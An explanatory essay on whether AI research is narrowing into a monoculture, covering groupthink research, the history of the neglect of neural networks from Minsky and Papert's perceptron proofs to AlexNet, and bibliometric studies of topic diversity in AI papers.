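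Frontier AI research meets some of the conditions for a hard problem. Only a few labs can afford the largest experiments, and each can run only a few of them. But a method worth switching to may be better than the current one by far more than two or three percentage points, the margin at which the effect vanishes. Universities can also keep testing neglected ideas on a small scale.

Secrecy between labs is harmful in a cascade model because it hides evidence that could correct a bad choice, but in Zollman's simulations it would help by keeping one lab's unlucky result from discouraging the others. A lab could avoid both dangers by sharing its results while paying a few people to continue with the method that currently looks worse.

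### Advice from the same machine

Scientists who never speak to one another may still receive the same advice if they use the same AI tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulated 100 scientists who each faced 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their research. The value of each decision depended on several others, much as a statistical technique may suit one kind of data and not another. In each round a scientist could copy a more successful neighbour, consult an AI system, or try changing one decision within their own expertise. They kept a change only if it improved their results.

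The AI system could advise on 10 of the 20 decisions. In the basic version, it recommended that everyone copy the most successful scientist's choices on those 10. Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often scientists consulted the system and how many decisions each could explore without it. They also varied how separable the problem was, meaning how little the best choices on those 10 decisions depended on the other 10.

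Uniform advice reduced transient diversity, measured by how many decisions two scientists differed on over a run, by 25% on average. The community still did better than it would have without AI when the two sets of decisions were largely separable and scientists consulted the AI at low to moderate rates. When the two sets depended more on each other, the advice made little difference, and frequent use made the results worse.

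The AI's advice produced early gains for both narrow and broad specialists. Scientists who could explore only five decisions by themselves kept small gains to the end, but those who could explore 15 often finished worse off than they would have without the AI. They had more to lose because they would have searched more widely on their own.

Fazelpour and colleagues also tested two remedies. In one, the system recommended the practices of a scientist picked at random from the top tenth, which helped only when the problem was highly separable. In the other, the system identified the single change that would most help the scientist who asked. This improved results on both separable and entangled problems, and it preserved diversity when scientists used it sparingly. But the simulated system had complete information about each scientist's work and the exact effect of every possible change, which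 no real adviser has.

The simulation did not model how many employers the scientists had, so it is not direct evidence about concentration in AI labs. But the same reasoning would apply to labs that copy part of a leading competitor's method. A training technique that suits one lab's data and model design may do little for another's, and a lab that tries it has less time for its own ideas.

### Groupthink and the evidence for it

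In all these models, people act on what they believe, but Irving Janis studied close groups whose members keep their doubts to themselves or stop looking for reasons to doubt. He developed his theory of groupthink in 1972 from four American policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor. He contrasted them with two decisions he considered good, the Marshall Plan to rebuild Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He later added the Watergate cover-up as his best example of groupthink.

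The first cause Janis proposed was cohesion, usually understood as members' attachment to one another and to the group. The others were isolation from outside experts, a leader who pushes a favoured option, no methodical way to weigh alternatives, similar outlooks among members, and high stress combined with low self-esteem and little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.

Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members think the group is invulnerable and morally right, explain away warnings, hold crude stereotypes of outsiders, censor their own doubts and believe that everyone agrees. They put pressure on dissenters, and some become what he called "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information. The group then considers too few options, neglects risks and looks mainly for information that supports its choice.

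Researchers have seldom tested the theory of groupthink. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in 25 years. Laboratory experiments rarely produced the full pattern that Janis described, and few found that it led to worse decisions. Groups whose leaders restricted discussion did discuss less, but their decisions were no worse. How much members liked one another generally had little effect. Turner and Pratkanis suggest that the theory spread because it was intuitively appealing, and find it ironic that scholars accepted it with so little scrutiny.

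Laboratory groups are a weak substitute for a cabinet or a company's leadership. Volunteers who met an hour ago have little to lose by disagreeing, and researchers have usually manipulated only a few of the causes of groupthink that Janis proposed at a time. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) found that studies had still adequately tested only a few of the 24 variables in Janis's model.

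Historical cases support the theory somewhat better. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) describes a study in which Philip Tetlock and colleagues systematically compared accounts of ten political decisions with an ideal pattern of groupthink. They agreed with Janis about which of his original cases involved groupthink. They also linked it to faults in how groups were organised and run, but found no evidence that cohesion was a cause. Another study looked at 19 international crises and found that decisions with more of the procedural faults on Janis's list had worse outcomes for American interests. This supports the idea that careless procedure leads to bad decisions, but it doesn't show that close relationships cause the carelessness.

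Many case studies of groupthink begin with a well-known failure, and anyone who looks back at a failure can usually find ignored warnings and overconfident remarks. To learn whether these symptoms predict bad decisions, researchers would also need to count how often groups with the same symptoms decided well. One study in Esser's review examined a success, the jury in the trial of the car maker John DeLorean. Most of the causes Janis proposed were present, but the jurors showed no symptoms of groupthink. The study mainly credited the jury's methodical procedure.

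Friendship among AI researchers is therefore poor evidence of groupthink. It would be more useful to know whether a lab's leaders announce their preferences before discussion begins, whether outsiders can challenge its plans, and whether it has a set procedure for considering alternatives. Private doubts also matter, but their absence would not rule out groupthink. Esser describes a reanalysis of Janis's cases in which members privately disagreed with the majority in only two of the six groupthink decisions. In the other four, they had come to share the group's view.

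### Signs that a consensus is warranted

None of these dangers shows that a particular consensus is mistaken. In 2013, the philosopher Boaz Miller proposed that outsiders should trust a consensus if shared knowledge explains it better than a common interest, a common bias or chance does. He named three conditions that make knowledge the more likely explanation.

A group's shared conclusion is better supported when several independent lines of evidence point to it. Gains that several labs report on the same benchmark count as little more than one line, because any flaw in the benchmark affects them all. A benchmark result, a theoretical explanation and a trial with real users could each be wrong, but probably for different reasons.

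Another condition is social diversity. The people who agree should include, for example, researchers in public and private institutions and people with different political views. A company's wish to sell its product might explain why its own staff believe in a method, but not why people with nothing to gain do too.

Miller also requires shared standards, so that people who appear to agree mean the same thing. Two labs might appear to agree that a model is safe when one means that it refuses dangerous requests and the other means that it does not deceive its users. But researchers often learn shared standards through the same training, which may also give them the same blind spots and so make their judgments less independent.

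Miriam Solomon, another philosopher, proposed a test of the whole community in her 2001 book *Social Empiricism*. Scientists choose theories partly because of the theories' successes and partly for unrelated reasons, such as pride or loyalty to a teacher. Solomon accepts that nobody can remove the unrelated reasons, and asks only that they favour each theory about equally and so roughly cancel out. She argues that evidence should influence scientists in proportion to each theory's successes. A theory that explains or achieves something its rivals cannot should therefore keep some of the field's effort, and complete consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the successes.

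Suppose method A has produced 18 notable results, and method B has produced two that A cannot match. Under Solomon's test, B would get roughly a tenth of the effort.

Past success is a reliable guide only if each method has had a fair trial. If 90 people work on method A and ten on method B, and each method produces one notable result for every five people, A will have 18 results and B two. B may have fewer only because fewer people tried it. Dividing future effort in proportion to total results would preserve the 90-to-10 split, even if that split had come about through a cascade.

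## The neglect of neural networks, 1969 to 2012

Neural networks, the method behind almost every frontier AI model today, once had few people working on them. From the late 1960s until the 1980s, the best-funded AI researchers in the United States thought they were a dead end, and after a revival most of the field lost interest again. The usual explanation is that a small elite caused the neglect, when two prominent critics published a damning book in 1969 and military funders backed their side. If that is right, a few well-connected laboratories can prevent an idea from getting the trial it deserves. But the computers of the time were also far too slow for the networks that eventually succeeded, so success may have had to wait for faster computers, whoever controlled the money.

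### Rosenblatt's learning machine

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published his first important papers on the perceptron in 1958. The perceptron had a grid of light sensors, a layer of "association units" that each responded to some pattern of light, and an output unit. The output unit multiplied each incoming signal by a number called a weight, added the results, and produced a "yes" if the total passed a threshold and a "no" otherwise. In a single-layer perceptron, training changes only these weights.

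Rosenblatt trained the machine on labelled examples. The procedure raised the weights of the active signals when the machine wrongly answered no and lowered them when it wrongly answered yes. If any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, this procedure will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and became his main critic, did not believe this at first but later accepted that it was mathematically correct.

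The Office of Naval Research, which paid for Rosenblatt's project, announced it to the press in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) shows that Rosenblatt was more careful in his technical writing. He acknowledged, for example, that his simplest machine could not recognise a square that had moved to another part of the grid, because it compared shapes only by how much they overlapped.

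### What one layer cannot compute

Some tasks are impossible for a single layer whatever the weights. The smallest is "exclusive or", which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, each either 0 or 1, and suppose the output unit receives them directly. It answers yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than the threshold *θ*. To be right in all four cases, the weights must meet four conditions:

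| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | no | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1 and 0 | yes | *w*₁ > *θ* |
| 0 and 1 | yes | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1 and 1 | no | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the conditions for the two yes answers gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must be greater than *θ*. That contradicts the last row, so no weights will work.

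The problem can be solved by adding a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on and whose signal has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the two inputs and a threshold of 0.5, the totals for the four rows are 0, 1, 1 and 0, which give the right answers. So a network with an intermediate layer can represent exclusive or. Researchers in the 1960s had difficulty getting a network to learn what its intermediate units should respond to. Rosenblatt's procedure could correct the final weights, but it could not determine how an intermediate unit had contributed to a mistake.

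Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert turned such examples into a general theory. They analysed perceptrons with association units and asked how many points of an image each unit had to be connected to. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) proved that to tell whether the number of lit points is odd, a perceptron needs at least one association unit connected to every point. Exclusive or is the two-point version of this task. They also proved that telling whether a figure is all in one piece requires units connected to more and more points as the image grows.

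Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgement in the history of modern technology. It was a bad guess, but they presented it as a guess and called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

Neural network researchers already knew about the limits of single-layer networks. Rosenblatt had written repeatedly about the problem of connected figures. His colleague David Block complained in a 1970 review that Minsky and Papert had mistaken a "temporary handhold" for the finished structure. Bernard Widrow, who led a neural network group at Stanford, told Olazaran that Minsky and Papert's proofs were largely irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had been studying.

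### From a narrow proof to a general verdict

Minsky and Papert did want to discourage work on neural networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits to "some hostility" and says they acted partly because they saw money and effort going into misguided applications. But he also says that more than half of *Perceptrons* described surprising things perceptrons could do. In his view, AI researchers were looking for one mechanism that would explain all intelligence, so they took a list of things perceptrons could not do as proof that neural networks were useless for everything.

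Papert wrote this when neural networks were coming back, and Olazaran points out that by then Papert and Minsky had reason to distance themselves from the verdict. Minsky had been blunter in 1981, when he told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book and that the book "put a stop to those". He thought it had been too thorough, because it left no easy problems for students.

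The dates do not fit that account well. Widrow's group had trouble training networks with several layers and by the mid-1960s was moving to other uses of its methods, such as adaptive antennas. The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and turned to robotics. When *Perceptrons* appeared, only Rosenblatt's group was still working on neural networks, and Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971. Minsky had been making his arguments at conferences since about 1960, so he may have contributed to the earlier decline. But the groups also could not get their more ambitious machines to learn, which gave them another reason to leave.

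In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), Olazaran argues that the official history of neural networks was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols such as words and logical statements. According to that history, Minsky and Papert showed that progress with neural networks was impossible, and researchers sensibly gave up. Symbolic AI benefited from the belief that it had no serious competitor, and its growing institutions made that belief harder to challenge.

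Olazaran argues persuasively that the limits of single-layer networks did not logically justify rejecting all neural networks. His explanation of why researchers rejected them is less convincing. He follows a school of sociology which holds that the end of a controversy decides which side counts as technically superior, so superiority cannot explain why the controversy ended. That assumption rules out the possibility that many people left because the networks did not work well enough, even though his own interviews and documents contain a good deal of evidence that they did.

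### Who had the money and the computers

The leaders of symbolic AI were Minsky at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon at what became Carnegie Mellon University, and John McCarthy, who moved from MIT to Stanford. Their main funder was the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). The sociologist James Fleck, whom Olazaran quotes, estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA preferred to concentrate its money in a few centres, which effectively kept other groups from competing because computers were so expensive.

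According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), one computing project at MIT spent about a third of its annual $2.3 million on AI. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, recalled that his agency could offer $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. MIT's AI researchers therefore got at least 15 times as much from a single project. But a Cornell colleague of Rosenblatt's said in 1971 that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so he may have had more than Denicoff remembered.

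Personal connections mattered for ARPA funding. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, recalled outsiders complaining that ARPA had an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were in (interview quoted in Koch and Peterson, 2024, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*). Twenty or thirty of the people ARPA funded also met to help it plan its next projects. Feigenbaum co-edited the most important early collection of AI papers, *Computers and Thought* (1963), which left out neural networks. The editors acknowledged this as a bias and justified it by saying that progress with neural networks was "barely discernible".

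This elite could plainly deny funding to a rival approach, but other things also counted against Rosenblatt. He had taken part in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance. From the mid-1960s Congress and the military wanted practical returns from research, and he was not promising any. A Cornell colleague blamed the loss of Rosenblatt's grants on the Mansfield amendment, which restricted the military to funding research with a direct military use.

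Two former officials doubted that more money would have helped much. Denicoff, who was defending his own agency's choices, thought large sums often make little difference. Marshall Yovits's opinion is harder to dismiss because he had funded Rosenblatt. He thought building a large perceptron with 1960s components would have been pointless.

Groupthink is a poor description, because the leaders of symbolic AI quarrelled in public. McCarthy complained that they ran "separate empires", and Minsky said he was pretty sure McCarthy's approach would fail. They also examined neural networks before rejecting them. Minsky had worked on them himself and spent years with Papert trying to prove what the networks could not do.

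Koch and Peterson quote a history that describes a "code of silence" among DARPA's grantees, who avoided embarrassing one another in front of the agency's managers. That would have kept doubts from the managers, but it doesn't show that the researchers hid their doubts from one another.

A few people with similar views had great influence over a single large funder, and others then took the reputation of *Perceptrons* as a reason to avoid neural networks. As with Palmer's search for stomach bacteria, a careful negative study persuaded nearly everyone to stop researching the subject.

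### The people who carried on

The American elite had less power abroad. Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima continued to work on neural networks in Japan, as did Teuvo Kohonen in Finland. Stephen Grossberg continued in the United States, including some years at MIT. He later said that Minsky and Papert had treated him with indifference and hostility there. Olazaran found that much of the neural network research in the 1970s moved towards neuroscience and psychology, and that Europe was relatively strong in it. A British government review of AI in 1973 gave brain-related computing as much attention as symbolic AI.

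Scattered groups kept working on neural networks, but they were slow to combine their results. Amari described a way to train networks with several layers in 1967, two years before Minsky and Papert called the problem open, but few researchers in the West knew of it. Fukushima designed a layered network for recognising images that applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture. This helped with recognising a square that had moved, a task Rosenblatt's machine had failed. Yann LeCun paired this kind of design with an effective training method only in 1989.

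The method was backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made famous in 1986. It starts with the error in a network's output and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The units have to respond gradually instead of switching between yes and no, so that small changes in the weights have measurable effects.

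A small network trained this way learned the exclusive-or function in 2,232 repetitions. Papert thought this could be read either as proof that neural networks were viable or as a sign that they were barely viable. According to the Association of American Universities, the Defense Department supported the research group around Rumelhart and Hinton. Military money had mostly gone to the rival approach in the 1960s, but it helped pay for the revival of neural networks.

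Symbolic AI meanwhile lost ground after DARPA, its main funder, changed how it judged research. In 1987 the agency held a competition between two programs that transcribed speech, one based on rules and the other on statistics. The statistical program won narrowly, and the following year it won easily. Koch and Peterson credit such contests with settling in two years a dispute that researchers had argued over for decades. During the 1990s and 2000s several families of methods competed, and a researcher could get any of them taken seriously by scoring well on a shared test.

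Neural networks nevertheless declined again. Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher who wrote the foreword to the 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, says in his note on that foreword that the research "died again" and returned two decades later as deep learning. Training the networks was slow, took a lot of fiddling, and could settle on a poor solution. Support vector machines, which separate categories by the widest possible margin, were easier to train and came with mathematical guarantees.

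This later decline is the best evidence that a closed elite was not the only cause of the neglect. Neural networks lost support even when the field was open to several methods and compared them by measured accuracy. But the comparison was not entirely fair, because the tests used small datasets and ordinary processors, and neural networks turned out to gain more than their rivals from larger datasets.

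In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a small programme that helped keep neural network research going. Hinton led the group, and its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They shared ideas, students and a conviction that most of their field rejected. Close contact here protected a minority view, and it could do so because the group had its own funding.

### AlexNet and the hardware lottery

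In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. Each program could give five labels per picture. AlexNet missed the correct label in all five guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The following year research on neural networks grew rapidly, while the number of publications on rival methods stayed flat.

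AlexNet contained little new theory. Koch and Peterson describe its design as nearly identical to that of LeCun's 1989 network, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. The increase was possible because the team trained the network on graphics processors and used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures that was far larger than anything academic researchers had used before.

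An idea wins what Hooker (2020) calls the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. *The Hardware Lottery* argues that this happens often in computing. Training a neural network mostly consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves many simple calculations that can run at the same time. An ordinary processor handles instructions more or less one after another and fetches its data from memory through a narrow channel. Graphics processors do many simple calculations at once because computer games require it.

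In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics processors.

Software had favoured symbolic AI too. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly used the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to build. Engineers designed special machines for AI in the 1980s, but most of those put into use suited symbolic programs. Chips made for neural networks were short-lived, because they cost too much to develop without a large market.

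Hooker's explanation overlaps with the one about the elite. McCarthy invented LISP, and ARPA's favoured centres had the best access to computers. But the elite could not have produced cheap graphics processors in 1975, because those depended on decades of progress in chip-making and on demand from millions of video game players.

### How much time did the neglect cost?

The answer differs for the years before and after backpropagation became well known. Slow computers do not explain why a convincing demonstration of learning in several layers took until 1986. The network that learned exclusive or was tiny. Even if each of its 2,232 repetitions took a thousand arithmetic steps, training would have needed only about two million steps, which a large computer of the late 1960s could have done in minutes. Hooker traces backpropagation to 1963. If more people had been working on the problem, somebody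 would probably have combined the algorithm with the available computers sooner, perhaps by ten years or more.

The neglect of neural networks in the 1990s and 2000s probably delayed AlexNet by a few years at most. Researchers were using graphics processors for neural networks by 2004, ImageNet appeared in 2009, and AlexNet succeeded about three years later. A larger and better-funded field might have gathered the pictures earlier, but ImageNet's builders relied on an online marketplace to pay thousands of strangers small sums for labeling them.

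These estimates rest on guesses about what a better-funded field would have done, and Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Researchers could narrow the range by rerunning old training methods within the computing limits of 1970, 1980 and 1990 to see which useful tasks a network could have learned at each date. Historians could also look for the proposals that ARPA turned down and the reasons it gave. Japan and Europe already provide some limited evidence. Their researchers were active and less dependent on ARPA, and they did not produce a practical breakthrough in the 1970s either, though their groups were small and often more interested in the brain than in useful machines.

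The case is famous partly because neural networks later succeeded. Analog computers, which represent numbers by continuous voltages, lost out to digital ones at about the time the perceptron fell out of favor, and hardly anyone accuses the supporters of digital computers of being closed-minded. Judging how often an elite shuts out good ideas would also require counting the poor ideas it was right to drop.

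### How far the comparison with today's labs goes

Some of the conditions of the 1960s have returned. A few organisations again control most of the computing power needed to test an idea at full scale, and the hardware again favours the leading approach. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which were designed to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI researchers now use. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could happen to text diffusion, an alternative way of generating language, because chip designers are optimising for the Transformer, the network design that most language models use.

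The quality of the evidence is very different. In 1969, symbolic AI had done well mainly on toy problems, such as small puzzles and simulated worlds of blocks. Its methods tended to fail on larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Even its later commercial products were brittle. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered a rule to exclude it.

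Deep learning has predicted the structures of proteins, outperformed pathologists at detecting tumours and taken over skilled work that symbolic programs never came close to doing. It has also improved for decades on tests that were open to rival methods. Today's agreement on deep learning therefore has a much better claim to be a warranted consensus than the earlier agreement on symbolic AI. ARPA was choosing between two unproven approaches, and in Kitcher's model the case for backing both is strongest in that situation.

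AI research also has more funders now. In the 1960s, one agency paid for most of the American work, so its advisers could block an approach almost by themselves. Today several companies and many private investors fund the field, and someone with an unpopular idea can go to another funder if one refuses.

But research on an unpopular idea may now be more expensive. Grossberg and Kohonen could make progress with mathematics and modest computers while neural networks were out of favor. If a new method's advantages appear only at the size of today's largest models, its supporters may need many millions of dollars to show that it is worth pursuing.

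## What publication records show about the narrowing of AI research

Publication records should show whether AI researchers have crowded into one approach since AlexNet succeeded in 2012. Several teams have sorted large collections of papers by topic or keyword and measured how evenly researchers spread their attention. Their results depend a good deal on what they count.

### Three measures of variety

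For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) started with 1.84 million papers from all fields, the latest from August 2020, on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. To find the AI papers, they took about 89,000 from four AI categories and added papers from other categories that used the same technical terms unusually often. They then sorted the papers into more than 550 topics using a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. One topic included the words "gpu" and "tensorflow", and another included "law", "ethical" and "stakeholders".

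The study measured variety in three ways. Balance depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version is the chance that two papers picked at random share a topic. The Rao-Stirling measure also depends on how different the topics are, judged by how rarely they appear in the same papers. The Weitzman measure adds up the differences between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has.

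Suppose a field has three topics: recognising photographs, recognising videos and logical reasoning. The distance between photographs and videos is 0.2, and the distance from either to logic is 1.

| Shares of photographs, videos and logic | Chance that two papers share a topic | Average distance between two papers (Rao-Stirling) | Total distance between topics (Weitzman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.49 | 1.2 |
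| 45%, 45%, 10% | 41.5% | 0.26 | 1.2 |
| 45%, 10%, 45% | 41.5% | 0.51 | 1.2 |

In the second row, nearly everyone works on closely related problems, but balance alone cannot distinguish that field from the one in the third row. The Weitzman measure depends on whether alternatives exist, not how much work they receive, so it is 1.2 in every row and would stay there as long as a few papers on logic kept appearing.

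Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, then stayed flat from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and then mostly levelled off. Klinger and colleagues got similar results with a different topic model, with a wider definition of AI, and with 1,000 papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end.

*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that AI research has focused on narrower themes in recent years. That claim is stronger than most of the study's results, because a field that has stopped becoming more varied has not necessarily narrowed. The study's data also end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared.

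### Companies and elite universities

Klinger and colleagues also compared papers that had at least one author from a company with papers that had none. They drew repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from each group, because larger collections tend to cover more topics. The company papers were less varied on every version of every measure. Companies did relatively more work on language, recommendation systems, advertising and hardware for deep learning, while universities did relatively more on health, law and ethics.

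The difference is much less clear between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared the variety of research at companies and other organisations, using 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each and adjusting for the year and the number of papers. Companies were less varied in eight of nine versions of the analysis, but only two of those differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. Nine further versions gave each organisation its own baseline, but these are hard to interpret because the baseline already includes any effect of being a company.

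Some of the narrowest organisations were universities. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon ranked near Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. These four were among the five universities that worked most with companies, and 60% of company papers had a university co-author. Companies may have drawn these universities towards their own interests or chosen partners who already shared them. Either way, the important divide may be between a well-connected elite and everyone else, and comparing companies with universities would partly hide it.

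Papers with a company author received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for the rest. Company papers also received about twice as many citations as others from the same year with similar topics and numbers of institutions, so popular topics alone don't explain the difference. Companies may therefore influence the field well beyond their own papers, which were less than a fifth of the total. But researchers also cite work because it is good or because its authors are famous. The typical paper in either group had little influence, with a median of one citation for company papers and none for the others.

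### A sharper break in 2017

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer change. They studied 7.2 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. From each paper's abstract, they took the ten words that best distinguished it from other abstracts of the same year. They then counted how many papers had each word among their ten and measured how unequal the counts were.

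Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use to study incomes. It is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for nearly all the uses. If *n* keywords have counts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, from smallest to largest, the coefficient is

*G* = 2(1·*x*₁ + 2·*x*₂ + … + *n*·*x*ₙ) / [*n*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ)] − (*n* + 1)/*n*

Four keywords with 25 uses each give a coefficient of 0. If one keyword has 70 uses and the other three have 10 each, the coefficient is 0.45.

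In computer science, the Gini coefficient of keyword counts was roughly flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. This means the average difference between the counts of two randomly chosen keywords grew from 52% to 66% of the average count. Citations also became more unequal, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then falling slightly.

Growth in the number of papers could explain part of the rise in the coefficient. Extra papers increase the counts of common keywords and add rare ones that appear only once or twice, so the counts become more unequal even if researchers' interests don't change. Lu and colleagues found the same rise with five or fifteen keywords per paper, but did not repeat the test with equal numbers of papers from each year. However, computer science also grew quickly before 2017, and the coefficient did not rise then.

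A larger problem is that the measure covers all of computer science. AI's share of the field's papers rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, which would make AI's vocabulary more common even if AI research were as varied as before. Lu and colleagues found that AI gained more new terms and lost fewer than the rest of computer science. Their keyword result is better evidence that computer science has narrowed towards AI than that AI research has narrowed.

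Studies of topics within AI disagree about whether research has narrowed. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) divided AI research into 150 topics and found that their shares became more equal until about 2012 and less equal afterwards. Klinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that variety rose between 2012 and 2017. *Paper Espresso* (2026) reports no narrowing, with up to 408 new topics appearing in a month. It measured the spread of attention across topics by entropy, which stayed near 7.9 bits, the value for a field with about 240 equally common topics.

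Stock phrases can also make papers look more alike than they are. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found an apparent loss of variety in the health and life sciences after 2022, much of which disappeared when the analysis left out 105 boilerplate terms. But the study does describe computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI.

### Many topics, one method

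Part of the disagreement arises because topics can multiply while methods converge. When researchers apply the same kind of network to images, speech, medicine and robots, a topic count shows growing variety. According to *Paper Espresso*, researchers working on diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, have moved from an older network design to the Transformer, which most language models use. Image generation and language remain separate topics, but they now share more of their methods.

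Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko (2026), in *Citations Are Late*, used a language model to count the designs mentioned in the abstracts of language-processing papers. In 2016, 43% of the papers used recurrent networks, which process text in sequence. By 2022, that share had fallen to 7%, while the Transformer's had risen from zero to 47%. The Transformer had replaced recurrent networks as the most common design, but its share was only slightly larger than theirs had been. These figures show that researchers moved together, but they don't clearly show that researchers were trying fewer designs.

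The choice of measure therefore matters for any claim about monoculture. Counting topics is the right way to check whether nobody studies AI for hospitals or courts, but it is almost irrelevant to whether every lab shares a hidden flaw in its network design.

### Researchers moving into AI

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They labelled each author each year as working in AI, systems or theory, based on the field in which the author published the most papers that year, and counted each change of label as a switch. Of the 918,862 switches, 53.8% were into AI.

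With only three fields, AI would receive many of the switches in any case. But if as many people left AI as entered it, AI could receive at most half of all switches, because every arrival would have a matching departure. Its 53.8% share therefore shows a net movement into AI of at least 70,000 switches over the 36 years. The net movement could be several times larger, because some of the other switches were between systems and theory. But 53.8% is also close to AI's share of papers in recent years, so it does not by itself show that AI attracts people out of proportion to its size.

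The labels are also broad. "AI" includes fuzzy logic, rule-based reasoning, evolutionary algorithms and QR codes, so a network engineer who takes up fuzzy logic counts as moving into AI, even though this adds to the variety of methods in AI. An author who publishes a systems paper one year and an AI paper the next also counts as switching.

Lu and colleagues conclude that mid-career researchers are the most likely to move into AI, with the probability peaking at age 31.8. However, they count age from a researcher's first publication, which would put the peak near the end of a career.

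Evidence from Lotfi and colleagues suggests that reviewers are also finding it harder to judge new work. Across 73,089 reviews, average reviewer confidence fell from 3.9 in 2017 to 2.9 in 2025 on a five-point scale. Only one conference series in the sample covers the whole period, so some of the fall may come from changes in which conferences were included. Lotfi and colleagues argue that reviewers who are short of time give too much weight to what they can easily check, such as a test score, and that this biases many of them in the same direction.

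Some conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this policy with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the others. Before topic matching, the strongest version of the policy gave those five about a third of the total weight in reviewer selection, instead of 5%. Accepted papers then clustered around the five scientists' interests. The simulation made reviewers' decisions depend far more on whether a paper suited their taste than on its quality, so the result shows only that the policy could narrow a field.

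### Nouns as ideas

Lu and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that each AI breakthrough uses up the variety from which the next one must come. To test it, they treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun enters the count once it appears in at least ten papers a year for two consecutive years. It drops out if it fails that test three years in a row, and it can return later. The active ideas are the nouns currently in the count.

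The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, then declined after each jump. The number of active nouns rose towards a ceiling and then fell below it, modestly after AlexNet and sharply after the Transformer. Lu and colleagues infer from this that bigger breakthroughs attract more of the field's attention and that the ideas they generate run out sooner.

Nouns are a crude measure of ideas because an existing word can take on a new meaning. "Covid" would register as a new idea, but the AI sense of "transformer" would not, since the word already meant an electrical device. The pattern held when Lu and colleagues used phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers this objection because "attention mechanism" is more specific than "attention".

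The ten-paper threshold is a bigger problem. It stays fixed as the field grows, so more nouns reach it simply because there are more papers. But the data come from a December 2025 copy of a publication catalogue. If that copy was missing some recent papers, fewer nouns would reach ten papers in the last years of the data, and the field would seem to be running out of ideas.

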